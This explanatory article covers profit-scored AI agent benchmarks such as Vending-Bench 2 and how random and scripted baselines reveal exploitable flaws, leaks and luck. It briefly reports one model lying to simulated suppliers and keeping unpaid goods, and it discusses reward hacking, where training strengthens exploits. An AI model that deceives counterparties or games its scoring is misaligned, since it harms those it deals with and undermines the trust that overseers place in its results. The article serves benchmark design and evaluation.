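# Exploitable LLM agent benchmarks and the random baselines used to detect them

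## How an agent can profit in a simulated market without sound analysis

Some benchmarks put a language model in charge of a simulated business or trading account and score it by the money it makes. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ended the year with an average of $15,514.70 over five runs, about 31 times its starting balance. By mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it with $16,484.21, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

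Such a balance shows that the model kept a business going. An agent that did nothing would spend its $500 on fees within 250 days, and the test stops early for any agent that misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. It is much harder to tell whether the money came from good business judgement, because the balance doesn't record how the agent made it. There is also no known best score to compare it with. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, but this is an estimate for good play, not the maximum possible score.

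Running an unskilled agent on the same test is one way to check whether a profit reflects skill. A random agent chooses its actions by chance and ignores what it observes, while a do-nothing agent takes no actions. If either makes money, a profit on that test is weak evidence of skill.

### Agents, environments and profit scores

An agent here is a language model that acts repeatedly in an environment, which is the simulated market or business with its rules, prices, accounting and scoring. The harness is the software that turns the environment's state into text for the model and the model's replies into actions.

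*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026), a set of economic tests for language models, uses a simple version of this loop. The agent has "getter" tools, which return information such as past prices and sales, and an "action" tool, which might set the price for the current period. After each action, the environment calculates the results from parameters the agent cannot see and moves to the next period. This happens 100 times. Stock-trading tests work in much the same way. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026), the harness gives the model a description of the market, the news and the agent's portfolio after every fifth trading day. The model returns a list of orders, and the harness fills them at the next day's opening price.

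The environment accepts orders from any policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions, so a ten-line script or a random number generator can trade in place of a language model. This makes it possible to compare language models with unskilled players.

A benchmark is a fixed test on which people compare many models. If the score is profit, nobody has to grade the agent's reasoning, because the environment records the result. The agent in Vending-Bench 2 is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count. The drawback is that the best possible profit may be unknown, as Fish and colleagues point out about the vending machine. The pricing task in EconEvals is simple enough to solve for the most profitable price in every period, so a score can be compared with the best possible one.

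Profit-scored benchmarks come in three forms:

- A backtest lets the agent trade a replay of past prices and news.
- A live arena lets the agent trade today's real market as prices and news arrive.
- A closed simulation generates its own prices, customers and suppliers by computer program, as Vending-Bench 2 does.

A live arena can't leak future data to a model, but each trading day happens only once, so a model released next year can't trade the same days. A backtest can be repeated, but the model may have read about the history it covers. A closed simulation can also be repeated, but its designers had to write every rule, and any of those rules may be wrong. Some tests don't use simulation. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models come up with their own businesses and try to make a profit in the real world.

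### Five sources of profit

The designers of these benchmarks want to reward sound analysis, which means using the available information to make choices that raise expected profit. For example, an agent sees in its sales records that cold drinks run out on hot weekends while crisps stay on the shelf. It orders more drinks before the next hot weekend and sells them all.

An agent can profit by luck, meaning that it could as easily have missed the profit. Suppose an agent buys a stock for reasons unrelated to the company, and the next morning a rival offers to buy the company at a high price. On a second run of the same test, the agent picks a different stock and loses money. Such differences between runs are normal because a language model's output is partly random, and Wang notes that the same agent can trade differently on the same days. The more agents a leaderboard includes, the more likely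 it is that one of them does well by luck. If 64 agents each toss a coin to guess whether the market will rise or fall, and do this six times, on average one of them will be right every time and finish at the top.

A third source of profit is exposure, the part of a return that comes from holding the market or a style of stock. If an agent buys shares in twenty large companies in January and holds them while the whole market rises by 12%, its account grows by about 12%. Anyone who held an index fund over the same period would have earned about the same return.

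Finance has a standard way of taking exposure out. In its simplest form, leaving aside the interest on cash, it splits a return as follows:

return = alpha + beta × market return + noise

Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market, and alpha is the return left after subtracting the part due to that exposure. An agent that keeps half its money in an ordinary mix of shares and half in cash has a beta of about 0.5. If the market rises by 10% and the agent earns 7%, exposure accounts for 5 points and the other 2 are alpha, though noise makes this split approximate. If the market then falls by 20% and the agent loses 10%, it has beaten the market by 10 points only because it held less stock, and its alpha is zero. Fuller versions of the formula also subtract what the portfolio earned by favouring small companies, fast-growing companies or recent winners. *From Knowing to Doing*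 (2026), which introduces a trading benchmark on Chinese stocks, objects to cumulative return as a score because it combines the drift of the market, these style tilts and real skill at choosing stocks.

However, it is easy to read too much into alpha, because it includes any return that exposure does not explain, such as gains from a lucky pick or an error in the data. Business simulations have a rough counterpart to exposure, but no standard formula for it. For example, a vending machine in a busy spot will sell drinks no matter who stocks it, so only the profit beyond what the location would earn anyway reflects the manager.

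A leak is information the agent has that would not have been available at the time of its decision. Wang describes a common case in which a headline comes out at 16:05, five minutes after the New York market closes, and the data files list it under that day's date. An agent that trades at the 16:00 closing price is then using news published after that price was set. Leaks can also come from the model's memory. In a replay of 2022, a model whose training text runs to 2025 may remember which stocks fell. This can happen in an invented world too, because its designers usually publish a description of it. According to 新智元, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that every product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a set sensitivity to price, although the model finished only twelfth.

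The last source of profit is a flaw in the benchmark, which can be a rule, bug or scoring choice that rewards something the designers did not intend to reward. Suppose a simulated wholesaler sells a crate of drinks for $20, but a bug makes it refund $25 for each returned crate. Buying and returning the same crate all year is then an exploit, because the agent makes $5 each time without serving any customers.

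Profiting from a coding error is clearly an exploit, but profiting from a scoring choice is more debatable. Vending-Bench 2 gives no credit for unsold goods, so an agent does best to empty its shelves by the last day of the year, whereas a real owner would restock for the following week. Most people would call that playing to the rules. A lie to a simulated supplier that wins a lower price and carries no penalty is harder to classify. The lie is part of the game if the benchmark is meant to measure how much money a model can make under the given rules, but if it is meant to show whether a model is fit to run a business, the lie is an exploit and the missing penalty is the flaw. The code alone is not enough to decide, because the answer depends on what the designers meant to reward, which they do not always state.

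### Why the balance looks the same, and why that matters

The environment adds income to an agent's balance and subtracts spending, so a dollar from the refund bug counts as much as a dollar from a well-chosen price. Five agents could each turn $10,000 into $11,200, each using a different one of the five sources, and the leaderboard would rank them equally. A real agent's profit is more likely to come from a mix of sources. Even models from the same company with similar balances can behave very differently. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol finished about $1,100 apart in Vending-Bench 2, but only Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for.

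Running the test several times reduces the effect of luck, but a steady score can still come entirely from something other than skill. Andon Labs gives a margin of ±$1,074 with Astra's five-run average, so chance is a poor explanation for a balance 31 times the starting money. A bug or a leak, however, can raise the balance in every run, and so can a rising market if each run replays the same year.

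Ranking models by their returns can measure how much each agent invested instead of how well it chose shares. When prices rise, an agent that puts all its money into shares will usually finish above a more careful agent that chooses better shares but holds fewer of them. When prices fall, the order can reverse, even though neither agent has changed. Wang tells developers of such agents that they cannot distinguish a better agent from a more invested one by returns alone.

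An exploitable score can do more harm when developers train a model on it. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward, makes whatever the model did before a high score more likely the next time. If the refund trick earns more than honest trade, training will strengthen the trick, and the rising score will look like progress. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) claims more broadly that models take to bad behaviour if their training environment rewards it and then find ways to justify it to themselves. Andon Labs tests these models but does not train them, so it infers this from their behaviour, not from a training experiment.

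People usually care about an agent's score because they want to know how it will perform outside the simulation, which depends on how it made its profit. Skill at reading sales records should carry over to a real shop, at least where real customers resemble the simulated ones. Profit from exposure to a rising market will continue as long as the market rises. Profit from leaked future information will stop on the first day of real trading, since nobody can supply tomorrow's headlines. A bug in the simulation will not exist in a real wholesaler's accounts, but a model that has learned to look for such flaws may look for them there too, and a real wholesaler can lose real money. A high score from exploits is therefore poor evidence of business skill, and possibly good evidence that the model tends to look for flaws to exploit, which an employer would want to know.

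### Two terms with two meanings

"Exploitability" has an older meaning in game theory, where a strategy's exploitability is how much an opponent gains by playing the best possible reply to it. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. Against a player who always plays rock, an opponent who always plays paper wins every round, so the exploitability is 1 point per round. Against a player who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best reply is still paper. It wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest, for a gain of 0.25 points per round. A player who picks all three at random with equal probability has an exploitability of zero.

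Here, a benchmark's exploitability is how much score an agent can gain through the benchmark's flaws, without the skill it is meant to measure. This is a property of the environment, not of a player, and it doesn't require an opponent, as the refund bug shows. The two meanings of exploitability can lead to opposite expectations for random play. In rock-paper-scissors, no strategy beats random play on average, but a random agent should do badly in a well-built business simulation. If it does well, that suggests the simulation is flawed.

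"Random walk" causes similar confusion because people use it both for an agent that acts at random, which is the random agent introduced above, and for prices that move at random. The next change in a random-walk price cannot be predicted from anything known so far, so the best forecast of tomorrow's price is today's. Such prices may still climb for weeks, and a chart of them can look full of trends, but those trends don't help predict the next change.

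Random agents and random-walk prices test different things. When a random agent trades real prices, which may be partly predictable, its results indicate what a trader can earn in that market without knowing anything. Random-walk prices give a capable agent nothing to analyse, so if it keeps making money over many runs, the likely explanation is a leak or a flaw. The random agent's usefulness as a baseline depends on its expected return being zero, which holds only under certain conditions on prices, costs and the orders it may place.

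## What a random agent's profit does and does not reveal

A random agent's expected return, meaning its average over many runs, is zero if its orders are unrelated to the price and it is as likely to bet on a fall as on a rise. A single run can still make or lose a lot of money.

### Where the zero comes from

Let hₜ be the number of shares the agent holds during step t, and let ΔSₜ be the change in the share price over that step. Holdings are negative when the agent is short, meaning that it has sold borrowed shares and will gain if the price falls. Before costs, its total gain over T steps is

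gain = h₁·ΔS₁ + h₂·ΔS₂ + … + h_T·ΔS_T

An agent that holds 10 shares while the price rises by $2 gains $20. If it is then short 10 shares while the price rises by $1, it loses $10.

A random agent picks hₜ without looking at prices, so hₜ is independent of ΔSₜ. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. Writing E[ ] for an average over many runs, this gives

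E[hₜ·ΔSₜ] = E[hₜ] × E[ΔSₜ]

If the agent is as likely to be short 10 shares as to hold 10, E[hₜ] is zero, and so is the product. This is true even when prices drift (rise or fall on average). If the price rises by an average of 10 cents a day, the agent makes an average of $1 on days when it holds 10 shares and loses an average of $1 on days when it is short 10, and the two kinds of day are equally likely.

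The argument also works on a single fixed price history, because we can average over the agent's own coin flips. This matters for backtests, which replay only one history. However much the market rose or fell in 2022, for example, a random agent that goes long or short by coin flip breaks even on average over repeated runs on that year's prices.

Individual runs can end far from that average. In *Zero alpha*, Ross simulated random trading on the assets of Alpha Arena, a trading contest between language models, with borrowing and trading frequency similar to the contest's. In late October 2025, two of the contest's models had more than doubled their money. About 10% of the random runs did as well as the best model. Among six independent random traders, there is about a 47% chance that at least one does this well, so chance alone could explain such a result from a contest winner.

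Reinvestment makes a random agent's average result harder to estimate from a few runs, a problem that fixed stakes avoid. Suppose an agent bets its whole account 100 times, gaining or losing 10% each time, and wins half the bets. It finishes with 1.1⁵⁰ × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.61, of its starting money. This is the typical result, but the average over all runs is still exactly 1 because a few very lucky runs make up for many losing ones. A tester who runs the agent five times will probably see mostly losses and could wrongly conclude that the environment is harsh.

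Trading costs push a random agent's average profit below zero. An agent that trades its whole account once a day at a cost of 0.1% loses about 22% of its money to costs over 250 days. A language model that traded once a month would easily beat it without knowing anything about the market. The random agent should therefore trade about as often as the model it is compared with.

The environment's rules can also make an agent's holdings depend on prices. Many brokers close a position when its losses reach a limit. Suppose the limit is $3 a share and the price climbs steadily from $100 to $110. A buyer gains $10, while a short seller loses only $3 before the broker closes the position, so an agent that picks a side by coin flip gains $3.50 on average. If the price instead rises to $103 and falls back to $100, the buyer breaks even, the short seller loses $3 and the coin-flipping agent loses $1.50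 on average. A random agent can thus make money on a trending history without any error in the code. The expected profit of zero also needs adjusting when the agent's orders are large enough to move the price.

### A random agent that can only buy

Some environments ban short selling. The agent's holdings are then never negative, so their average is above zero and the drift no longer cancels out. With a constant drift,

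expected gain = average holding × drift per step × number of steps

An agent that holds either 0 or 10 shares by coin flip holds 5 on average. If the price drifts up by 10 cents a day for 250 days, the agent gains $125 on average, all of it from exposure to the rising price.

Suppose a language model earns $180 in this market. It beats the random agent by $55, but it could have done so just by holding 7.2 shares on average, without timing its purchases well. A fairer baseline is a random agent with the same average holding as the model. For stock picking, Wang recommends a closer match, comparing each of an agent's decisions with random choices on the same day and in the same sector.

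Buying and holding is a useful second comparison. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, considered rules that switch between holding a share, shorting it and keeping cash. If the expected price change is never negative given the available information, no such rule has a higher expected profit than buying and holding. In such a market, timing its purchases cannot raise an agent's expected profit above that of buying and holding, even if the agent finishes well ahead of a random one.

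### Why no strategy profits from random-walk prices

Random-walk prices allow a much stronger conclusion, because it covers every agent, however clever. Such a price is a martingale, meaning that its expected value tomorrow is always today's price. A random walk also requires the price changes to be independent and to follow the same distribution at every step, but a martingale doesn't. An agent may therefore be able to forecast that a martingale price will move a lot tomorrow, but not whether it will rise or fall on average.

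The proof is short. When the agent chooses hₜ, it has seen everything up to step t − 1. Given that information, hₜ is a fixed number, so

E[hₜ·ΔSₜ | what is known] = hₜ × E[ΔSₜ | what is known] = hₜ × 0 = 0

hₜ may depend on all the charts and news the agent has studied, but every step still adds zero on average, and so does the whole run. Roch (2012), in *Lecture 4*, calls this theorem "You can't beat the system". Fama traces the idea to Louis Bachelier, who proposed in 1900 that a speculator's expected profit should be zero, and credits Paul Samuelson and Benoit Mandelbrot with the first rigorous treatment in the 1960s.

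*A Martingale System Theorem for Stock Investments* (Vanderbei, 1990) proves a version of the martingale system theorem for investors who add money over time. It shows that investing a fixed sum every month, which financial planners often recommend, has no advantage over any other schedule that doesn't use knowledge of the future. It also shows how to rescale a drifting price to remove its expected growth, so that the theorem applies.

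In a benchmark with random-walk prices, this means that neither sound analysis nor exposure can produce systematic profit, so any such profit must come from a flaw or a leak.

The theorem requires the agent's holdings to be bounded, meaning that they can never exceed some fixed limit. *Martingales*, a set of lecture notes from KTH, a Swedish technical university, illustrates why with a gambler who bets $1 on a coin and doubles the bet after every loss. The first win recovers all the losses and leaves the gambler $1 ahead, but guaranteeing that profit requires unlimited money.

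With a limit of ten bets, the gambler wins $1 with a probability of 1,023 in 1,024 and otherwise loses $1,023, so the expected gain is again zero. Yet a tester who runs this strategy 50 times has a 95% chance of seeing a profit every time. Frequent profits therefore aren't enough to show that an environment is flawed, and the tester has to compare them with the money the agent put at risk.

*E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) describes how to measure the evidence in a bettor's winnings. If a bettor starts a fair game with $1 and can never owe money, the probability that its capital ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, and the probability that it ever reaches $100 is at most 1%. These limits hold no matter how long the game lasts, so a tester can watch the balance and stop at any time. If an agent grows its account twentyfold on random-walk prices, that is therefore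 strong evidence of a flaw or leak. The doubling gambler needs $1,023 to cover its possible losses and finishes with $1,024, so its $1 profit is almost no evidence.

A flat balance is weak evidence that the environment is sound. Chugg and colleagues point out that a bettor can play so cautiously that it never makes money even when the game is unfair. A model that earns nothing on random-walk prices may have missed a flaw or not traded at all.

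### How generated prices can fail to be fair

The theorem applies only if the generated prices are a martingale, and a designer can easily get this wrong. *Multilinear Superhedging of Lookback Options* (Garivaltis, 2018) describes a stock that either doubles or halves each period with equal probability. A $1 holding becomes $2 or 50 cents, which is $1.25 on average, so expected wealth grows by 25% each period. The price can still look fair because a doubling and a halving cancel out. A random agent that can only buy will profit on average, even if the accounting has no bugs. The price would be fair if it doubled with probability one third and halved with probability two thirds.

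More realistic simulations have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a designer draws each day's change in the logarithm of the price from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2%. The expected price then grows by about 0.02% a day, or 5% over 250 days. A buy-and-hold agent would earn this 5% on average, even though the designer believed the market had no drift. Designers usually correct this by lowering the average daily log change by half the variance.

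Another mistake is to force every price series to end where it started, which a designer might do to remove drift. Vanderbei showed that this favours an investor who spends the same amount at every step. Suppose the price starts at $10, moves to $11 or $9 with equal probability and then returns to $10. Money invested at $11 loses 9.1%, while money invested at $9 gains 11.1%, for an average gain of 1%. An agent that works out the pattern can do much better by buying only below the starting price. A random agent that buys or sells a fixed number of shares would still average zero profit on such prices, so its results wouldn't reveal the mistake.

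### Flaw A: a small credit on every trade

A simple game shows how these tests differ. The price moves up or down by $1 at each step with equal probability. The random agent flips a coin to decide whether to buy or short-sell one share, then closes the position one step later. It gains or loses $1 on each round trip, so its gain per trip has an average of zero and a standard deviation of $1.

Suppose a rounding error credits the agent with 2 cents on every round trip. The agent now gains $1.02 or loses 98 cents each time, for an average gain of 2 cents. The random agent profits from this flaw, but the profit is hard to see because a typical win or loss is 50 times as large. After 1,000 round trips it has gained $20 on average, with a standard deviation of about $32, so about a quarter of such runs still end in a loss.

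Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models. Adapted to a one-sided test of a single average, it becomes

number of trades = (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of one trade ($1) and δ is the size of the flaw ($0.02). A tester who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm uses z_α = 1.645. For an 80% chance of detecting a real flaw (80% power), the tester uses z_β = 0.84. The formula then gives about 15,450 trades. A 1-cent flaw would require four times as many, about 62,000.

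With 250 trades, roughly one for each trading day of a year, the same test can reliably detect only flaws of about 16 cents per trade or more, eight times the size of Flaw A. Flaw A could therefore still be present even if a random agent breaks even over a simulated year.

Pairing each trade with its opposite cancels the effect of random price moves. The tester runs the same step of the same price path twice, buying a share in one run and short-selling it in the other. If the price rises, the buyer gains $1.02 and the short seller loses 98 cents. If it falls, the two results swap. The total is a 4-cent gain either way, so the tester can find the flaw with one pair of trades instead of the 15,450 unpaired trades that would probably have revealed it.

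The method also works when there are fees. If the stated fee is 3 cents per round trip, a pair should lose 6 cents. With Flaw A it loses only 2 cents, and this 4-cent difference reveals the error even though the random agent now loses money on average. A tester should therefore compare the total with the stated fees rather than zero.

Pairing works only if the environment can replay the same path, usually by reusing its random seed, and the agent's order doesn't change the price. Some actions also have no mirror image. For example, a shop can't order minus 50 cans of cola.

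Ordinary language-model tests use a milder form of pairing, in which two models answer the same questions and the tester compares their scores on each one. If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula for paired differences gives half the variance of an unpaired comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that controlled experiments can detect differences several times smaller when testers also average out the randomness in each model's answers. Mirror-image trades reduce the noise further because their price gains are exact opposites and cancel.

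### Flaw B: orders filled at an old price

Now suppose there is no credit and the environment fills every order at the previous step's price. If the price rises from $100 to $101, an agent can see this and buy at $100. One step later it can sell at $101, whatever the price has done in the meantime, and make $1 without any risk.

An agent that buys after every rise therefore gains $1 on every trade. This doesn't contradict the theorem about random-walk prices, which assumes that the agent chooses its holdings before each price change. Here the agent sees the rise first and then buys at the old price.

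The random agent still averages zero under Flaw B. It buys after half of the rises and short-sells after the other half, so its gains and losses cancel. Mirror-image pairs also fail to reveal the flaw, because the buyer gains $1 and the short seller loses $1, for a total of zero, just as in a sound environment. Running more trades won't help, because the random agent's true average is exactly zero.

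A tester can find this flaw only with an agent that reacts to what it observes, though a one-line script is enough if it follows the right rule. In a fair version of the game, the chance of winning five trades in a row is 1 in 32, or about 3%, which is below the usual 5% significance threshold. A script with the opposite rule, buying after every fall, would lose $1 per trade. That is equally suspicious, because no rule should lose more than its trading costs on average when prices follow a random walk.

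The tester doesn't know in advance which rule a flaw will make profitable, so trying several makes sense, such as buying after rises, buying after falls and trading only at the open. Trying many rules also makes it more likely that one profits by luck, so the tester should rerun any profitable rule on fresh price paths.

### Flaws that chance rarely reaches

Other flaws increase profit only after an unusual sequence of actions. Suppose an agent chooses from ten actions at each step, and a bug increases its account by 50% whenever it takes four particular actions in a row. A random agent completes the sequence about once in 10,000 steps, so the bug adds 50% / 10,000, or 0.005%, to its average return per step. If trading costs 0.05% per step, the agent still loses about 0.045% per step, and its average return does not reveal the bug.

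An agent that knows the sequence can repeat it every four steps and multiply its money more than fiftyfold in forty steps, even after costs. The flaw therefore makes the benchmark almost worthless as a measure of skill, even though it hardly affects the random agent's average.

A random agent could still help find this bug if the tester looked at the largest single gains instead of the average. About 30,000 random steps give a 95% chance of hitting the sequence at least once, and a sudden 50% jump would stand out. But each extra action in the sequence multiplies the number of steps needed by ten, so a six-action exploit would take about 3 million.

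A random agent may also lose the game before it reaches the flaw. Tufano, Aghajani and colleagues (2022), in *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games*, planted artificial slowdowns in two simple games and compared three kinds of agent over 1,000 rounds, repeating the comparison ten times. In CartPole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart, the slowdowns occurred at two positions away from the centre. An agent trained only to play the game hit at least one of them in a median of 706 of the 1,000 rounds, and an agent trained to look for them did so in 984. The random agent rarely hit any, partly because it dropped the pole so quickly. Similarly, a random agent running a shop would never reach a bug in the year-end accounts if it went bankrupt in its second week.

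These slowdowns didn't affect the score, but a similar search can look for exploits that do. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) describes training agents on the hockey game NHL 26 to find exploits that score goals at a high rate. The equivalent for a benchmark scored on profit is to train an agent only to maximise the balance and then inspect how it did so.

Such searches can miss flaws too. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a simulated market in which orders move the price, but large orders move it much less per share than small ones. With their values, ten purchases of one share raise the price by a total of 0.001, while a single sale of ten shares lowers it by only about 0.00013. A trader can push the price up with many small purchases and then sell everything at once before the price falls much.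 Fast trading carries an extra cost, but if the trades are small enough, the expected profit is positive. The trader must start and finish with no shares, so none of this profit comes from exposure.

The researchers trained a reinforcement learning agent on this market without telling it the pricing rule. At moderate volatility, the agent learned to exploit the rule better than a conventional method that knew the rule's form but had to estimate its values from noisy data. The conventional method did better at low volatility, and every method failed at high volatility because large random price movements hid the flaw. A tester who controls the simulation should therefore lower the volatility before searching for flaws of this kind.

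### Which test finds which flaw

A random agent can detect flaws that reward trading itself, but it misses flaws that reward a particular response to information, because it never uses information. For example, if the harness leaks tomorrow's price into today's data, the random agent still breaks even.

Leaks through the harness and leaks through the model's memory need different tests. A harness that reveals the next price will also do so on generated prices, so a capable agent will make money on a random walk. A model that profits from remembering the real prices of 2022 will lose that profit on generated prices, so the environment will look sound even though the original backtest is still compromised. One way to check for memory is to keep the real history up to the moment of decision and replace what follows with randomly drawn price paths.

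| Source of profit | Does a random agent profit? | Test that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting credit on every trade | Yes, if the credit exceeds the costs, but noise can hide it | Mirror-image trades, compared with the stated fees |
| Stale fill (orders filled at an old price) | No | Simple scripted rules on random-walk prices |
| Rare action sequence | Almost never | An agent trained to maximise the score, or a check of the largest single gains |
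| Leak through the harness | No | A capable agent on random-walk prices |
| Leak through the model's memory | No | Randomised futures, or dates after the model's training data ends |
| Drift | Only if it buys more than it sells short | Buy-and-hold, or a random agent with the same average holding |

### Economies that create wealth

All of these tests compare the agent's profit with zero, or with a loss equal to its costs. This makes sense when an agent only trades shares at a fair price. But in many simulated economies, the agent also receives money for other reasons, so an unskilled agent can make a legitimate profit.

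A random agent can profit from interest and dividends alone. In the simulated stock market in Lopez Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, a share pays an expected dividend of $1.40 and the interest rate is 5%, so the fair price is $28 ($1.40 / 0.05). At that price, shares and cash both pay 5%, so an agent that moves money between them at random will earn about 5% before costs, and so will an agent that does nothing. A language model that earns 4% in such a market has done worse than an agent that never trades.

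The do-nothing agent provides the missing baseline. Subtracting its return from every other agent's return leaves the part that came from trading, which is about zero for the random agent before costs.

A shop is more complicated, because opening it creates profit even if the owner makes poor decisions. Suppose a shop buys drinks for $1 each and has 100 potential customers a day, who will each buy one drink at any price up to $2. The shop also pays a $2 daily fee. A do-nothing agent stocks no drinks and loses $2 a day. A random agent stocks enough for everyone and picks a random price between $1 and $3. Half the time, the price is too high and it sells nothing. The other half, it earns an average of 50 cents on each of 100 drinks. Its average profit after the fee is $23 a day, even though the simulation has no flaw.

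In this shop, a positive result for the random agent mostly measures how easy the business is. The best possible price is $2, which yields $98 a day. If a language model earns $60, it beats the do-nothing agent by $62. A random agent would have gained $25 of that by opening the shop, and the other $37 depends on choosing better prices than chance would. That $37 could still include profit from exploits. A flaw that increases profit only when an agent reacts to the sales records in a particular way would raise the model's score and leave the do-nothing agent at −$2 and the random agent at about $23.

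## Zero-intelligence traders in laboratory markets

Random bets on whether a share price will rise or fall break even on average. In a market where buyers value goods more than sellers do, each trade can create wealth, and random traders as a group can collect nearly all of it. Economists discovered this by accident. In the late 1980s, Shyam Sunder taught a course at Carnegie Mellon University in which students wrote programs to trade with each other. The students also wanted to compete against Sunder, so he and Dan Gode wrote a one-line program that picked prices at random.

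A market of twelve copies of this program achieved about 99% of the possible gains from trade, almost the same as a market of students. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that he and Gode blamed this on a software error and spent months looking for it. They found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

### The double auction and its efficiency score

In these experiments, each buyer learns privately what a unit of a good is worth to them, and each seller learns what a unit costs. A buyer who values a unit at $100 and pays $75 earns $25. In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asks, and a trade occurs when a bid is at least as high as an ask. Many stock exchanges run a continuous version, in which traders can post prices at any time and each trade happens at the price of the earlier quote.

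Allocative efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the market realises:

efficiency = realised gains / possible gains

Suppose two buyers value a unit at $100 and $70, and two sellers have costs of $40 and $80. The best outcome is a single trade between the $100 buyer and the $40 seller, which creates $60 of surplus. If the $70 buyer trades with the $40 seller first, that trade creates only $30. The $100 buyer can still buy from the $80 seller and create another $20, which brings the total to $50 of the possible $60, an efficiency of 83%.

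If the $100 buyer pays the $40 seller a price p, the buyer earns 100 − p and the seller earns p − 40, which adds up to $60 at any price. Efficiency therefore depends on who trades with whom, and bargaining badly over the price does not lower it.

### Random traders with and without a limit

In experiments published in 1993, Gode and Sunder compared business students with two kinds of random program, which they called zero-intelligence (ZI) traders. The unconstrained traders, ZI-U, picked random whole-number prices from 1 to 200, even if it meant a loss. The constrained traders, ZI-C, also picked at random, but a buyer never bid more than its value and a seller never asked for less than its cost. Neither kind learned or used market data.

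According to Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, every market had twelve traders. The students traded for four minutes at a time and the programs for 30 seconds. Gode and Sunder repeated the comparison with five different sets of values and costs. Niu and Parsons (2009), in *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*, reprint the average efficiencies, in per cent:

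| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZI-U (no limit) | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
| ZI-C (no losses) | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| Students | 99.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 90.2 |

The constrained random traders (ZI-C) were more efficient than the students in three of the five markets. Even the unconstrained random traders, which ignored losses, reached 90% efficiency in two markets, because a trade between a high-value buyer and a low-cost seller creates wealth at any price, even if one of them loses money. In Market 5, an efficiency of 90% is only four points above the unconstrained traders' score, though it sounds high. In Market 4, perfect traders would have scored less than two points higher than ZI-C. A benchmark that scores a group of agents on efficiency should therefore report what random traders score under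 the same rules.

### How the rules produce efficiency

In later work, Gode and Sunder asked which rules were responsible. One is the rule that lets traders try again if they fail to trade. Suppose one buyer values a unit at $100, one seller has no costs, and the buyer's bid and the seller's ask are random prices between $0 and $100. The bid is at least as high as the ask half the time, so a single round has an expected efficiency of 50%. With up to five rounds, the chance of a trade rises to 97%.

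Another is that the highest bid wins. If many buyers who value the unit at $50 join the market and the seller accepts the best bid, one of them will almost certainly bid close to $50. The $100 buyer then wins only by bidding more than that, which happens half the time. When it loses, the trade still creates $50 of the possible $100, so expected efficiency is 75%.

Efficiency is lowest when one buyer values the good at $100 and the others value it at $50. If the others valued it at $90, they would win more often but waste only $10 each time, while at $10 they would waste $90 but rarely win. Sunder puts the lower bound on efficiency at 75% when traders must honour their bids and the highest bid has priority. The bound rises to 81% when sellers also post asks.

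Small changes to the auction rules can undo the result. In the original experiments, each trade cancelled all remaining bids and asks, so the random traders drew new prices. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this feature and finds that avoiding losses is no longer enough for an efficient market. Learning then raises efficiency sharply, whereas it lowers efficiency slightly when traders redraw after each trade. A designer measuring how well agents learn could therefore get opposite answers from two auctions that differ only in this rule.

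### Why individual traders still need skill

Gode and Sunder showed that rules can make a market efficient without clever traders, but a trader can still gain from being clever. In the four-person market above, any price between $70 and $80 balances supply and demand, because exactly one buyer and one seller want to trade at it. If the $100 buyer pays $75, it earns $25 and the seller earns $35. If it pays $45, the market is still 100% efficient, but the buyer earns $55 and the seller earns only $5.

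Profit dispersion is the root-mean-square gap between what traders earned and what they would have earned at the equilibrium price, where supply equals demand. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) notes that Gode and Sunder found higher profit dispersion among ZI-C traders than among people. According to *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019), Gode and Sunder recommended this measure over efficiency as a marker of intelligent trading.

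Mixed markets show the value of skill more directly. Niu and Parsons describe experiments at IBM in which people traded alongside adaptive programs. The markets were about as efficient as those in earlier research, but the programs earned about 20% more than the people, which the efficiency of the whole market alone would not have shown.

### Whose rule is the no-loss limit?

Gode and Sunder treated the ban on loss-making prices as part of the market's discipline, like a rule that buyers must be able to pay. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no real exchange could enforce it, because an exchange can check how much money a buyer has but not what the good is worth to that buyer. They conclude that refusing to trade at a loss is the trader's decision, and that the gap between ZI-U and ZI-C measures a small amount of rationality, not the effect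 of the rules.

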